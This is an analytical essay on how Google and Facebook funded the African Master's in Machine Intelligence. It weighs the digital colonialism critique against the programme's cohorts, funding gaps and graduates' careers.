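# Big Tech funding of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence and the digital colonialism debate

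## How the programme began and who paid for it

The African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) is a one-year postgraduate degree in machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) launched it in Kigali, Rwanda, in September 2018, with money from Google and Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021). Students pay no fees, and their scholarship also covers living costs. In *How a Masters programme in machine intelligence is closing an African tech gap*, Murray MacKay called it the first dedicated master's degree in the subject in Africa.

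The programme's two sponsors are among the foreign technology companies that critics of digital colonialism say dominate poorer countries by owning their digital infrastructure, data and software. Whether a free degree fits that pattern or works against it depends partly on how much the companies gave, how many students they funded, and whether they are still paying. AIMS and the companies have published this information only piecemeal, and some of it is inconsistent.

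### The institute and the degree

The physicist Neil Turok founded AIMS in Cape Town in 2003 to give graduates from across Africa advanced training in mathematics. Further centres opened in Senegal (2011), Ghana (2012), Cameroon (2013) and Rwanda (2016), according to AIMS South Africa (2022). A centre in Tanzania closed in 2018. The *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements* (2025) of the AIMS-NEI Foundation (UK), the network's British fundraising charity, records 3,820 alumni from 46 African countries, 35% of them women. Governments, foundations and companies fund the network. The largest recent sum in the report is $56 million from the Mastercard Foundation for 2024 to 2031, while the five host governments together contributed just over $4 million in 2024–25.

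AMMI adopted AIMS's unusual teaching method. Students live on campus alongside full-time tutors. They study two subjects for three weeks each, with lectures in the morning and problem-solving and computing sessions in the afternoon, according to AIMS Senegal's *Annual Report 2021* (2023). Most lecturers are visitors. AIMS announced at AMMI's launch that lecturers from around the world would teach in blocks of three to six weeks, so someone with a post elsewhere can give a whole course in one trip. An early example was Marc Deisenroth, a lecturer in statistical machine learning whom Imperial College London seconded to Kigali.

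The programme's founder and director is Moustapha Cissé, a Senegalese researcher who had worked at Facebook and ran Google's AI centre in Accra from 2018 to 2022, according to allAfrica's *Moustapha Cissé dans le classement TIME des 100 personnalités les plus influentes* (2026). Applicants need a bachelor's degree in mathematics, computer science or a related branch of engineering, normally with an average of B or better. Unusually for a master's degree, AMMI's *Admissions* also requires each student to agree to mentor an undergraduate at their old university during the year, and then an AMMI student after graduating. Teaching is in English and lasts about ten months.

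### The money

Only Facebook has stated the amount of its support. In July 2018 it promised $4 million and teaching by researchers from its laboratories in New York, California, Montreal and Paris. The company called this a "multi-year commitment" but did not specify the number of years or give a yearly breakdown. No later statement confirms that AIMS received the full amount. Facebook expected its investment to reach "hundreds of African students in the coming years".

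The first four cohorts for which AIMS published a size add up to about 180 students. If the $4 million went to those four cohorts alone, it came to roughly $22,000 a student. This figure is only illustrative, because nobody has published what a year at AMMI costs or how the sponsors divided the bill. The $4 million was a large sum for AIMS, about as much as all five host governments contributed in 2024–25, but a very small one for Facebook.

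Google's share of the funding is unknown. AIMS repeatedly names the company as a founding partner in its notices but never states an amount, and a search for a figure elsewhere turned up nothing. In a June 2022 statement carried by Brand Spur, a business news site, Google vice-president Yossi Matias said the company was happy to continue funding AMMI. Google and AIMS were then signing a further agreement, for sponsored research, also without a stated amount.

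AIMS also put some of its own resources into AMMI. AIMS Senegal's annual report describes the degree as "fully funded by our partners Google, Facebook and AIMS NEI", the last being the body that coordinates the AIMS network. The usual description of a degree paid for by two companies leaves out this contribution. AIMS has not published what share of the funding it provided.

Two other sums from Google are mentioned in the same context, but neither funded AMMI. Google was a donor to the network before the degree existed. AIMS's *Our Partners* credits it with helping to establish the Senegal and Ghana centres through a charity called Friends of Perimeter Institute, and a headline on Perimeter Institute's *African Institute for Mathematical Sciences* page records a US$2 million award from Google to AIMS's expansion plan, the Next Einstein Initiative. The award may well be the money that went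 to those two centres, though neither page makes the connection. Google DeepMind's *A new generation of African talent brings cutting-edge AI to scientific challenges* (2024) describes a much later grant of $4.5 million from Google's AI laboratory, which pays for a different master's degree, AI for Science, at AIMS South Africa. Counting that grant as AMMI funding would overstate what Google gave the older programme, perhaps by a great deal.

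### How many students

No single source lists AMMI's cohorts, so the table below combines several. The figures for the first two come from AIMS's press notices announcing the launch, the call for a second intake in 2019 and the call for a third. The January 2021 figure is from AIMS Senegal's *African Master’s in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)*, and the next is from the centre's annual report. Jérémie Mabiala is the only source for the last two. He recalls being one of 15 students in 2024 in *African Masters in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Scholarship*, and writes in *Resident tutor fellowship at AIMS Senegal* that he stayed on the following year to tutor a group of about the same size.

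| Cohort | Campus | Students | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Rwanda | 31, later given as 30 | 40%, later given as 43% |
| 2019–20 | Ghana and Rwanda | 77 | 32% |
| From January 2021 | Senegal | 39 | 33% |
| 2021–22 | Senegal | 35 | No figure found |
| 2024 | Senegal | 15 | No figure found |
| 2025 | Senegal | About 15 | No figure found |

The two figures for the first cohort's size differ so little that one student leaving could explain it. The gap between 2022 and 2024 is harder to fill. In its annual report, published in October 2023, AIMS Senegal wrote that its campus had welcomed more than 80 AMMI students of 20 nationalities, with the largest shares from Sudan (21%), Senegal (16%) and Cameroon (15%). The two Senegal cohorts before that date total 74 students, which leaves a handful unaccounted for, perhaps from a small intake in 2022–23.

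Despite the gap in the figures, the overall decline is clear. AMMI's intake more than doubled in its second year, when the programme ran on two campuses, then halved, and by 2024 it was about a fifth of its peak. None of the sources explains why. Less money could have caused this, but so could a shortage of visiting lecturers or a decision by AIMS to prioritise other degrees. The known cohorts total just over 210 people across seven years, which only loosely meets Facebook's target of "hundreds".

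AMMI's home page reports an acceptance rate of 6%, a graduation rate of 91%, students from 23 countries and a student body that is 47% female, without giving the years these figures cover. The acceptance rate is plausible, since Facebook's 2018 announcement put the older AIMS master's degrees at around 6,000 applications for 250 places, or about 4%. The share of women is more doubtful, since no cohort with a published figure reached 47% and the two largest were near a third.

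In August 2021, AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master’s in Machine Intelligence* (2021) put the number of AMMI graduates at "close to 200", but according to the statement in Brand Spur ten months later, the programme had trained "over 100". The lower figure is more believable. AIMS's own cohort sizes show that the programme had admitted about 147 people by August 2021. The 39 in Senegal had started their ten-month course only that January, so at most about 108 people could have finished. The August figure may include students who had been admitted or were expected, or it may be wrong.

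The most recent count of AMMI alumni is lower than enrolment figures suggest. The trustees' report for the year to June 2025 gives 144 alumni to date, 48 women and 96 men, which is consistent with its total for the whole network. Yet AMMI had enrolled at least 182 people by 2022, and if 91% of them graduated, there should be about 165 alumni from those years alone. AIMS may count each person only once, under the first degree they took, and its Senegal centre says that graduates of its other master's degrees go on to AMMI. Or the AMMI figure may be out of date, since 144 is very close to the 147 students in the first three cohorts. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of about 150 alumni, possibly more.

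### Where things stand in 2026

No public source shows an AMMI cohort studying in 2026. The last traceable call for applications closed on 30 November 2024, and the last known cohort is the one Mabiala tutored in 2025. The trustees' report still lists AMMI, in the present tense, among the network's programmes, but records no graduates for 2024–25. This is odd because a ten-month course that began in early 2024 should have ended within that accounting year, and the report contains no explanation.

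More recent news from the host campus, on AIMS Senegal's *Un nouveau chapitre commence à AIMS Sénégal* page, covers a graduation ceremony in July 2026, the arrival of a new class on 5 October and a set of short professional certificates in artificial intelligence and automation in Dakar, but does not mention an AMMI intake. AIMS Senegal did write about the degree when *TIME* put Cissé on its 2026 list of influential people in AI. *AIMS Network Celebrates Moustapha Cissé’s Inclusion in the TIME100 Most Influential People* (2026) discusses it under the heading "The AMMI Legacy" and calls him the programme's founder and director, but mentions no current students and no funder. The word "legacy" may imply that the programme has ended, but publicity writers also use it loosely.

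In December 2025 AIMS opened applications for 2026 across its five centres. Its *Call for Applications* (2025) covers two degrees and omits AMMI, but this is weak evidence that AMMI has closed. AMMI has always recruited through its own website, and the call also omits AI for Science, for which the trustees' report describes four years of scholarships. Mabiala describes his tutoring post as one in the "Machine Learning stream" at AIMS, which might mean that AIMS has begun to fold AMMI into its general master's degree. But this is a single phrase on a personal website, and AIMS has announced no such change.

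The programme's home page still lists Facebook and Google as partners, but it is poor evidence of who pays now. The latest event on it is a call for applications from August 2023, and it uses the name Facebook, which the company gave up in 2021. AMMI's *About* page still lists Cissé as head of Google's centre in Accra, a job he left in 2022, and gives the number of AIMS alumni as 2,400, well over a thousand short of the current total. Somebody did pay for the later cohorts, since Mabiala's scholarship in 2024 covered tuition, accommodation and living expenses, but he does not say who.

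Google's position is the better documented of the two. The trustees' report lists the company first among donors with whom AIMS was in talks "to renew existing grants and secure additional ones". It does not identify the grants, and the talks may not have concerned AMMI, since DeepMind was paying for the newer degree in South Africa. The charity's accounts cannot resolve this, because the charity had no income that year and AIMS channels donors' money through its Rwanda centre.

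Meta is not on that list of donors. The latest dated document that describes the company as a current funder of AMMI is the Senegal centre's October 2023 report, which covers the academic year 2021–22. There is no sign that Meta made a second pledge after the $4 million of 2018, and a multi-year grant made that year could easily have run out by now. There is also no known announcement that Meta has stopped paying, so it is not known whether the company still contributes.

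## What algorithmic colonization means and whether a sponsored degree is a case of it

Writers who call Big Tech's conduct in Africa colonial mean different things by it, and AMMI fits some versions of the charge better than others. Michael Kwet, a scholar of technology and empire, is mainly concerned with who owns the digital infrastructure, while Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist born in Ethiopia, focuses more on whose ideas are built into the software.

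Using South Africa as a case study, Kwet (2019) argued in *Digital colonialism* that American multinationals control the architecture of the digital world (software, hardware and network connections), and that this control lets them collect rent, watch users and shape political and cultural life. In a later essay of the same name for the Transnational Institute, he defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another country politically, economically and socially. He compares the server farms of Amazon and Microsoft to the heavy machinery of the old empires, and data to their raw materials.

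Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, cites Kwet and sometimes calls her own subject "digital colonialism" too. Her term, algorithmic colonization, means domination by corporations through imported algorithms and "AI solutions", where earlier colonisers used force. A master's programme owns no cables or servers, so in Kwet's account it could count only as support for the firms that do. In Birhane's account, teaching could itself be a means of domination, because it shapes what students regard as problems and solutions.

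Birhane's paper never mentions AMMI. She writes that she rejects "a particular business model", not AI in general or even AI first developed in the West. Anyone who judges the degree by her argument is therefore applying it to a case she didn't address.

The argument rests on four premises, though she does not number them:

- Foreign technology firms seek control of Africa's digital infrastructure and public debate for profit.
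- The tools they export carry Western values and often suit African conditions badly.
- These imports stunt local products and leave the continent dependent.
- The language of aid makes all this look legitimate.

### Infrastructure and public debate

Birhane's main example of the drive for control is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was using satellite images and population data to map the population density of most of Africa. She argues that the company gave itself authority over what counts as knowledge of the continent's people. The example shows a foreign firm taking on work that usually belongs to national statistics offices, but not that Facebook profited from the map or that any government lost the ability to count its own citizens.

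For her broader claim that Western firms control much of Africa's digital infrastructure, she relies on an opinion article, *Digital colonialism is threatening the Global South* (Kwet, 2019). Its opening examples, Google and Facebook in online advertising, Uber in taxis and Netflix in television, show market dominance rather than ownership of infrastructure. Better evidence has since come from NTU (2026), a university in Singapore, which puts Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity at 1%, most of it in South Africa, and describes African governments and businesses as largely dependent on foreign companies to host their data.

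Birhane and Esther Mwema, an artist and specialist in digital inequality, later studied an undersea internet cable from each of AMMI's two sponsors: Equiano, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Meta's 2Africa. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), which gave an award to the art project behind the study, they found that the companies set the projects' goals without consulting indigenous communities. They also pointed out that Alphabet had named its cable after Olaudah Equiano, an African abolitionist, and laid it along the routes of the slave trade. Their recommendations include renaming the cable and giving African states regulatory authority over such projects.

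Africa has many undersea cables besides Meta's and Alphabet's two, 2Africa and Equiano. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists several older ones, the earliest from 2001, and notes that their ownership varies. Mozilla's statement that the two companies' projects let them own the infrastructure that carries "up to 95 percent of Africa's internet traffic" sounds as if nearly all of it passes through their cables. In the Chaos Computer Club's *Undersea Cables in Africa*, a notice for a talk by Mwema, the same figure describes how much of the internet's traffic between continents travels by undersea infrastructure in general. The trend in who finances the cables does support Birhane, however. Writing in The Conversation, the scholar Jess Auerbach Jahajeeah observes that public-private partnerships used to finance most cables, and that Alphabet, Meta and China's Huawei increasingly do so now.

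Google itself has linked its cables with its teaching, though this does not make AMMI part of a cable business. In *A New Blueprint to empower Africa's next generation of AI builders*, the company calls itself a "long-term partner in Africa's digital transformation", cites its Equiano and Umoja cables, and says its new work on AI skills deepens the same commitment. Someone applying Birhane's premise could reasonably see the degree as part of a long investment in African markets. That would give the sponsors an ordinary commercial motive, but it would not show that they gained control over the degree.

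Birhane's own experience complicates the part of the premise about public debate. After she spoke at CyFyAfrica, a technology conference in Tangier in 2019, the hosts invited her to submit her reflections to their journal, then rejected them as too critical. Her attack on technology companies appeared instead as *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2019) in *Real Life*, a magazine that was funded by Snapchat and described itself as editorially independent. This is only one magazine, but it shows that sponsorship need not silence criticism.

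### Foreign values and local conditions

Birhane's clearest example of a bad fit comes from medicine. She cites a 2019 study by Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond, who found that mammography, a success in rich countries, is not an effective way to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger, the disease is often advanced when they reach a doctor, and treatment is scarce, so physical examination serves them better. This is good evidence that a solution that works in one place can fail in another, but it applies to software only by analogy.

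Her AI example comes from Johannesburg, where the surveillance company Vumacam runs a network of "smart" cameras. Drawing on Kwet's reporting, she writes that the software mostly flags the behaviour of black people as unusual, most often that of manual labourers such as construction workers. If so, the software is repeating a long-standing South African prejudice. The case supports her warning that AI reproduces the injustices of the society around it, but gives less support to the idea that the problem comes from abroad.

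AMMI imports much of its teaching. In *Look to Africa to advance artificial intelligence*, a 2018 essay in *Nature*, its founder Moustapha Cissé reported that more than 30 experts from around the world had agreed to teach in Kigali. He wrote that AMMI had the best curriculum in the world, judged by its lecturers. A reader of Birhane might answer that a brilliant lecturer from Montreal does not necessarily know which problems matter in Rwanda. The mathematics is the same in both places, but foreign priorities would enter through the choice of examples, datasets and research projects, so AMMI's thesis topics would be better evidence on this point than its list of lecturers.

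Cissé and Birhane share a complaint about who builds AI. She objects that the people who build it are mostly white, middle-class men from the global North. He argues that the near absence of Africans from the field can make its products discriminatory, and recalls a 2016 conference in Barcelona where he was one of fewer than 10 black people among more than 5,000. AMMI is a direct response to this complaint.

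They disagree about whether training more Africans is enough. In her 2019 essay, Birhane criticised African start-ups as well as Western firms, and said ethics and privacy hardly feature at events such as the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning conference with chapters across the continent. She dropped the reference to the Indaba from the 2020 paper but kept the complaint about local enthusiasts. By her standard, an exploitative lending app built by an African graduate in Nairobi is no better than one built by a Californian, so what AMMI teaches its students to ask about a system would matter more than where they come from.

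### Local products and dependence

Birhane offers little evidence that imports stunt local software development. She relies mainly on a quotation from a web page by a group called Knowledge Commons Brasil, according to which Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses and local producers are reduced to making add-ons for foreign packages. Her citation gives neither a date nor a method for the figure. Even if the figure is right, it does not show whether cheap imports have held back Nigerian firms or Nigeria imports software because few of its firms can write it. We also can't tell whether 90% is unusual without figures for other countries.

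If a shortage of skilled people is part of the reason, AMMI should help. Birhane's argument is hardest to use against the degree on this point, because she wants young Africans in AI to create "programs and databases that serve various local communities", which requires roughly the kind of training AMMI gives.

The level of the training strengthens the point, because a company that wanted only customers could teach people to use its products. In a study of digital skills in Africa, the German development agency GIZ (2025) found that private-sector organisations most commonly offer basic and foundational training. A master's degree in machine learning is much more advanced and prepares students to design and train models. But it reaches far fewer people, and a graduate who can build a model still needs data, computing power and an employer or investor. If foreign companies supply all of these,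 the skill alone will not end the dependence Birhane describes.

Kwet's work suggests a subtler way a degree could deepen dependence. He argues that giving schools free devices loaded with Microsoft or Google software helps these companies in "capturing future software developers", who grow used to the tools and later prefer them. Machine-learning students could form similar habits, since the field's two best-known programming libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook. But both are free and open-source, the kind of software Kwet wants schools to use, and students who learn them can take their work elsewhere. His worry applies better to rented cloud computing, where he points out that an open licence means little because the program runs on somebody else's machines.

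#### The cassava model

Birhane's example of the alternative she wants does not match its source. To show the value of "locally developed technology", she cites a machine-learning model that detects early disease in cassava, a staple crop, and credits it to "Wayua, a Kenyan researcher and her team". Her source, Karen Hao's 2019 MIT Technology Review article *The future of AI research is in Africa*, credits the model to Google, whose researchers had worked with farmers in rural Tanzania. Charity Wayua, who led an IBM research centre in Nairobi, appears in the article's next paragraph with a different example, a model that sorts cancer reports. IBM's Johannesburg team built that model.

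According to its source, the paper's example of local technology came from one of the companies the paper criticises. Even if Wayua's team had built it, the credit would still have gone to an American corporation's laboratory.

The full history involves more than these two companies. *iCassava 2019 Fine-Grained Visual Categorization Challenge*, the report of a 2019 cassava competition, lists earlier work on automated diagnosis, including a paper that Mwebaze presented in 2014 at a conference on mobile technology in Africa. *Using Transfer Learning for Image-Based Cassava Disease Detection* (2017) describes a model that researchers from Penn State, the University of Pittsburgh and the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture trained on photographs from Tanzanian fields. It identified one common disease, cassava brown streak, with 98% accuracy. *Assessing a mobile-based deep learning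 model for plant disease surveillance* (2018) describes a later smartphone version, which used Google's TensorFlow and 2,415 leaf images from the institute's fields in Tanzania. The smartphone version sounds much like the model Hao describes, although she does not name the project.

The mistaken attribution undermines a neat division between local and foreign technology, but it is confined to one sentence and does not refute Birhane's account of lending apps or surveillance. She had already allowed that Western AI can be useful, and the cassava work seems to have met a real need. That work depended on Tanzanian fields, crop scientists, American universities and a Google library. AMMI is a similar mixture of local and foreign contributions. Hao's article describes the degree and quotes Cissé at length, but does not mention who paid for it. Birhane cited the article without discussing the programme,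 and her silence should not count as either approval or criticism.

### The language of aid

Birhane argues that phrases such as "connecting the unconnected" let companies present profit-seeking as a rescue. She raised the same doubt about AI for "social good" in *Algorithmic Colonization* (2019), a talk at a machine-learning workshop. Her fullest example is digital lending in Kenya. Two of the country's most prominent lending apps, Branch and Tala, are run from California and use data from borrowers' phones to help assess them. She writes that the industry promises to lift people out of poverty but in practice profits from keeping them in debt.

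She adds that Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company, made a profit of $620 million in 2019 and paid it out to investors, including Britain's Vodafone, which held 40% of the shares. But by her own figures the Kenyan government held 35%, so about $217 million of it would have gone to the Kenyan state. That money does not help a borrower who cannot repay, but it would mean that not all of the wealth left the country.

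Of the four premises, this one is the easiest to apply to AMMI. The degree is free, its sponsors are rich, and its students come from some of the world's poorer countries. Such a gift is good publicity and can make regulators and the public think better of companies whose other business in Africa deserves scrutiny. Toussaint Nothias, a media scholar who has studied free but limited mobile internet access in poorer countries, warns in NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics* that "we should never conflate free of charge and free".

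The warning is useful, but it concerns a different kind of gift. Someone with free access to a few websites can use only what the provider allows, while an AMMI graduate keeps the education and can use it to work for a rival, advise a government or criticise the sponsors. The premise about generous language fits AMMI best but proves the least by itself, because companies use the same words when they are doing some good and have nothing to hide.

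### Objections to the colonial comparison

Cissé's essay is still the best statement of the opposing view. He wanted AI expertise to spread beyond North America, Europe and Asia so that Africans could apply it to their own needs, and he saw corporate sponsorship as a beginning. He also called for a pan-African strategy, a pan-African AI fund, a network of African research institutes and a common legal framework. Birhane could endorse much of that list. Cissé was hardly neutral, since he was moving from one of the sponsors to the other. Still, his plan suggests a fair way to judge the sponsors' money, by asking whether it led to institutions that Africans fund and govern or took their place.

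His call for a fund also suggests that little other money was available in 2018. If the choice was between a degree paid for by Facebook and Google and no degree, taking the money was sensible. Critics could reply that having only one offer is a form of dependence. Auerbach Jahajeeah makes this point about cables, arguing that poorer countries often have little choice but to accept wealthy companies' terms. The students may have gained from the offer even if AIMS was in a weak position to bargain over it.

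A related objection is that AMMI's organisers and students take part willingly. An African researcher organised it, an African institute runs it, and far more people apply than it can admit. Calling them colonised seems to deny that they can judge their own interests. But a relationship can be imperial even when the local partners are willing. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian points out that empires usually governed through local authorities and middlemen, known as compradors, and that colonial trade also involved exchange, however unequal. He is not writing about AMMI, and his argument would be too broad if it counted every African who works with an American company as a comprador. The useful distinction is between local partners who can say no to the sponsor and carry on, and those who cannot.

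Slobodian himself thinks that words like "empire" can rouse people against real injustices but add little to the analysis of corporate power. In *Colonialismo digital*, a 2026 review of 51 academic works, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo report a stronger objection from Antonio Casilli and Stefano Calzati, who think that loose parallels trivialise colonial history and empty the word "colonialism" of its meaning. The review separates writers who use colonialism as a metaphor from those who trace how old colonial relations continue through technology. It cites Birhane's 2020 paper as an example of the metaphorical use and suggests "data extractivism" as a better term for that use.

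That is a little unfair to her. The second group, which the review approves of, includes her cable study and an argument she had already made in 2020, that imported algorithms impoverish local products. The suggested replacement, "data extractivism", would also exclude AMMI, because a degree does not harvest users' data.

Casilli proposes a stricter test. Before calling something colonial, he would look for Western-style institutions in former colonies, the adoption of a coloniser's language, and the replacement of existing systems of knowledge and work. AMMI is a Western-style degree taught in English, so it meets the first condition and arguably the second, although in Senegal the colonial language was French. But most African universities would meet these two conditions to the same extent, with or without Google's funding. On the third, there was apparently no earlier African master's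 in the subject for AMMI to replace.

Defenders of the comparison say it is more than a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, regard the taking of data as a real form of colonial extraction. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, adds that digital rights activists from the global South spent a decade developing and popularising the idea, which makes it difficult to dismiss as an academic fashion. Academics in richer countries have since taken it up in large numbers, and they led 36 of the 51 works in the Spanish review. But the activists' role does not establish whether the term fits a particular programme.

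Nothias's definition, which García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo quote, is demanding enough to be useful. It describes a system in which a handful of powerful actors extract profit, data, labour and natural resources, make people dependent on their products, reproduce or create forms of violence, and impose cultural values in the name of progress and benevolent aid. AMMI involves powerful actors and benevolent aid. There is no sign of violence or data extraction in the degree itself, and the evidence on dependence and values is mixed. Whether AMMI extracts labour depends on who employs the graduates and on what terms.

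## Where graduates go and who gains from their training

When Facebook announced its support for AMMI in 2018, it described the funding as part of its commitment to "a more diverse talent pipeline". It hoped that a significant share of graduates would take doctorates or join industrial and public laboratories "in Africa and beyond", but did not promise to keep them on the continent. Facebook argued that the people working on machine learning were too few and too alike, which left their products open to bias. By that reasoning, graduates who left Africa would be as much of a success as those who stayed.

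AMMI's founder, Moustapha Cissé, told AIMS in 2021 that he wanted to train young scientists who would advance machine intelligence across Africa "for the benefit of its society". According to AIMS, he said at the launch that his "secret dream" was for AMMI alumni to teach every course within five years.

That had not happened by 2025, seven years on. Mabiala names Laurens van der Maaten and Natalia Neverova as the lecturers of two computer vision courses that year. Both were established researchers before AMMI had any graduates. Mabiala, a student in 2024, was the resident tutor. He ran introductory bootcamps in Python, PyTorch, linear algebra and machine learning, and helped students with their coursework. So alumni have taken over some of the teaching below lecturer level. AMMI has not published a full staff list, so other alumni may have taught whole courses. Five years was optimistic,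 because a first-cohort graduate who went straight into a doctorate could barely have finished it by then.

### Three different complaints

Critics of programmes like AMMI often combine three claims: that graduates leave Africa, that they work for the sponsors or similar firms, and that Africa loses as a result. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

Showing a brain drain would require tracking graduates for years, because someone who earns a doctorate in Montreal may later take a job in Dakar. The result also depends on whether losses are counted for each country or for the continent as a whole. AIMS's statistics count a Rwandan who settles in Ghana as retained, even though Rwanda has lost a graduate.

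A talent pipeline is easier to detect, since doing so requires only a list of the graduates' employers. A company can recruit graduates in Accra as easily as in California, so where they live is irrelevant.

The claim of an overall loss is the hardest to test because it depends on what graduates would have done without AMMI. If a graduate would have emigrated anyway, AMMI did not cause the loss. If she would have stayed home and never learned machine learning, her country loses a capable mathematician when she leaves, but it would not have had her as a machine-learning specialist without AMMI.

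### A Google engineer in Accra

Abigail Annkah earned her first degree at the University of Ghana and joined AMMI's first cohort in Kigali. According to Google's *How Abigail Annkah is using AI to improve maps in Africa*, she then won a competitive residency at the company's research centre in Accra, which led to a permanent job as a research software engineer. She was still there in 2025, according to Launch Base Africa's *The $250M Researcher*, an article on the scarcity of Africans in leading AI laboratories.

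Annkah returned to Ghana after a year of training abroad, so hers is not a case of brain drain. It is a case of a talent pipeline, since one of AMMI's two sponsors hired her. Whether Africa lost by it depends on what she would otherwise have done and on who benefits from her work. In a 2022 statement in Brand Spur, AIMS credits her with helping to add millions of missing buildings to Google Maps. People in those places can use the map for free, while Google owns it and earns money from it. A critic might prefer that she had done the same work for a public mapping agency, but would need to show that an agency had a job to offer her.

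She was not the only recruit. Google's *How AI is helping African communities and businesses* quotes Google vice-president Yossi Matias as saying that many AMMI graduates had continued their studies or gone into industry, including at the Accra centre. AIMS lists Facebook among the places where members of the first cohort had internships or residencies. Neither Matias nor AIMS gives numbers.

Emmanuel Chinyere Echeonwu is harder to classify. He already had a master's degree from Glasgow, paid for by Nigeria's Rivers State government, when he joined the first cohort. AIMS's *#AlumOfTheWeek* (2022) reports that by 2022 he was a doctoral student at Nnamdi Azikiwe University, with a fellowship Google had awarded him in 2021. Google was supporting research he did at a Nigerian university, and the fellowship may have helped keep him there.

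### Interns in Toronto

Visiting lecturers gave AMMI students a route to Canada. Richard Zemel, research director of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, taught in Kigali and was so impressed that he offered internships to six of the 31 students. *Vector hosts internship program for African machine learning students* (Gormely, 2020) follows two of the interns. Fadel Thior, from Senegal, was about to start another internship at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Aisha Alaagib had co-authored a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and planned to return to AIMS as a tutor and researcher.

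Both said they wanted more experience abroad before going home. A count in Toronto in 2019 would have shown six departures, at least one of them probably temporary. The Vector interns also complicate the idea of a pipeline to the sponsors, because a visiting academic recruited them and could have done so whoever paid for the degree.

Other schemes give AIMS graduates a similar route. The University of Tübingen's *AIMS* page describes a programme that has offered AIMS master's students fully funded nine-month research visits to Germany since 2022. The visits are meant to be temporary, but spending nine months in a research group is a good way to find a doctoral supervisor.

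### The missing tracer study

These careers may not be typical, because institutions like to publicise their successes. A tracer study would show whether they are, but none has been published for AMMI. The only outcome figure comes from *African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS)*, an article by Nakiyingi, an AIMS employee. It puts AMMI graduates' rate of transition into employment at 81% as of December 2022, the highest of the network's master's degrees. That is encouraging for graduates' prospects, but Nakiyingi does not break the figure down by country or employer, so it cannot support or refute the brain drain claim or the pipeline claim.

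The figures for AIMS as a whole are better, and they suggest that most alumni stay in Africa:

- Sadeski, Allinson and colleagues (2015), in *Mid-Term Evaluation of the AIMS-IDRC/DFID Program 2010-2017*, an outside evaluation, found that 30% of alumni were still outside Africa ten years after AIMS.
- An undated AIMS page, from when the network had 960 graduates, puts the share living in Africa at 60%.
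- Nakiyingi gives 78%, but only for alumni in employment.
- A poster by AIMS (2026) gives 74% "retention within Africa", without a method.

The evaluation's ten-year figure can cover only about the first two classes, since AIMS had opened just 12 years earlier. About half the alumni also did not answer the evaluation's survey. Nakiyingi's percentage leaves out people still studying, and 35% of alumni were in further study, many of them presumably abroad. That may explain why her figure is a little higher than the poster's.

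None of these rates is a reliable guide to AMMI. The evaluation found that 80% of AIMS graduates were studying or working in universities, where jobs are usually tied to a place. Machine-learning graduates have skills that foreign companies want, so they may leave more often, but those companies can also hire them remotely, which may make it easier to stay.

To gauge AIMS's effect, the evaluation also compared its students with rejected applicants. Among the cohorts of 2003 to 2008, 63% had finished or were taking a doctorate, compared with 23% of rejected applicants. Part of that gap must exist because AIMS chose stronger candidates. Better evidence comes from the evaluators' interviews with current students, most of whom could not have afforded a master's degree abroad. If AMMI's students were in the same position, many of them would not have had such training without the scholarship. Thior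 told Gormely that he knew of no other AI programme in Africa. Echeonwu has a degree from Glasgow, however, so some students did have alternatives.

#### An invented cohort

An invented cohort of 30 graduates shows how far the verdict depends on the claim. None of these numbers describes a real AMMI class.

| Destination (invented) | Graduates | Living in Africa? | Working for a sponsor or similar firm? |
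|---|---|---|---|
| Google's research centre in Accra | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Remote jobs with American companies | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| African universities, companies and ministries | 8 | Yes | No |
| Doctorates in Canada and Europe | 6 | No | No |
| Technology companies in the United States | 2 | No | Yes |

Of the 30 graduates, 22 (73%) had stayed in Africa, and 16, more than half, worked for the sponsors or similar firms. These figures seem to offer little support for the charge of brain drain but strong support for the charge that the programme is a talent pipeline.

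The table cannot show whether Africa lost, because it doesn't show what the 30 graduates would have done without the degree. Eight now work in AI for African employers. If only three would have done so without the degree, those employers gained five specialists, but if 12 would have, they lost four. This count leaves out wages, taxes and whatever the doctoral students do later.

### What is known about African AI talent

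Recent evidence on the wider market shows an outflow of talent, but most of that evidence is imprecise. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) lists Nigeria among countries where three to four times as much digital talent leaves as arrives. Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026), in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, write that data scientists and academics often emigrate to Europe or North America for better laboratories, steadier funding and higher pay, but do not say how many leave.

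*Talent Landscape Mapping & Pathways for the African AI/LLM Language Models Initiative* (2026), a report for the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, asked 11 experts to name the main barrier to developing AI talent in their region. Only one chose brain drain, while five chose weak links between universities and industry and four chose a lack of funding for learners. The survey is tiny, but the report also includes interviews. One participant accused Europe and America of "stealing our talent" with lucrative doctoral positions. Another described a surplus of junior people in Egypt and a shortage of senior ones, who move abroad or work remotely for firms in Europe and the Gulf. If the same is true elsewhere, a one-year master's degree adds to the surplus of junior people, and the loss comes several years later, once they are senior.

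Remote work makes the old idea of brain drain less useful. At a technology summit in Kampala in May 2026, speakers complained that Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Meta were hiring African engineers for remote jobs, according to a summary of the Daily Monitor's *African Tech Leaders Urge Unified AI Rules to Curb Talent Exodus* (2026). These engineers do not appear in migration statistics, and AIMS would count them as retained. The summary includes no figures, and some of the speakers run African technology companies that compete for the same people.

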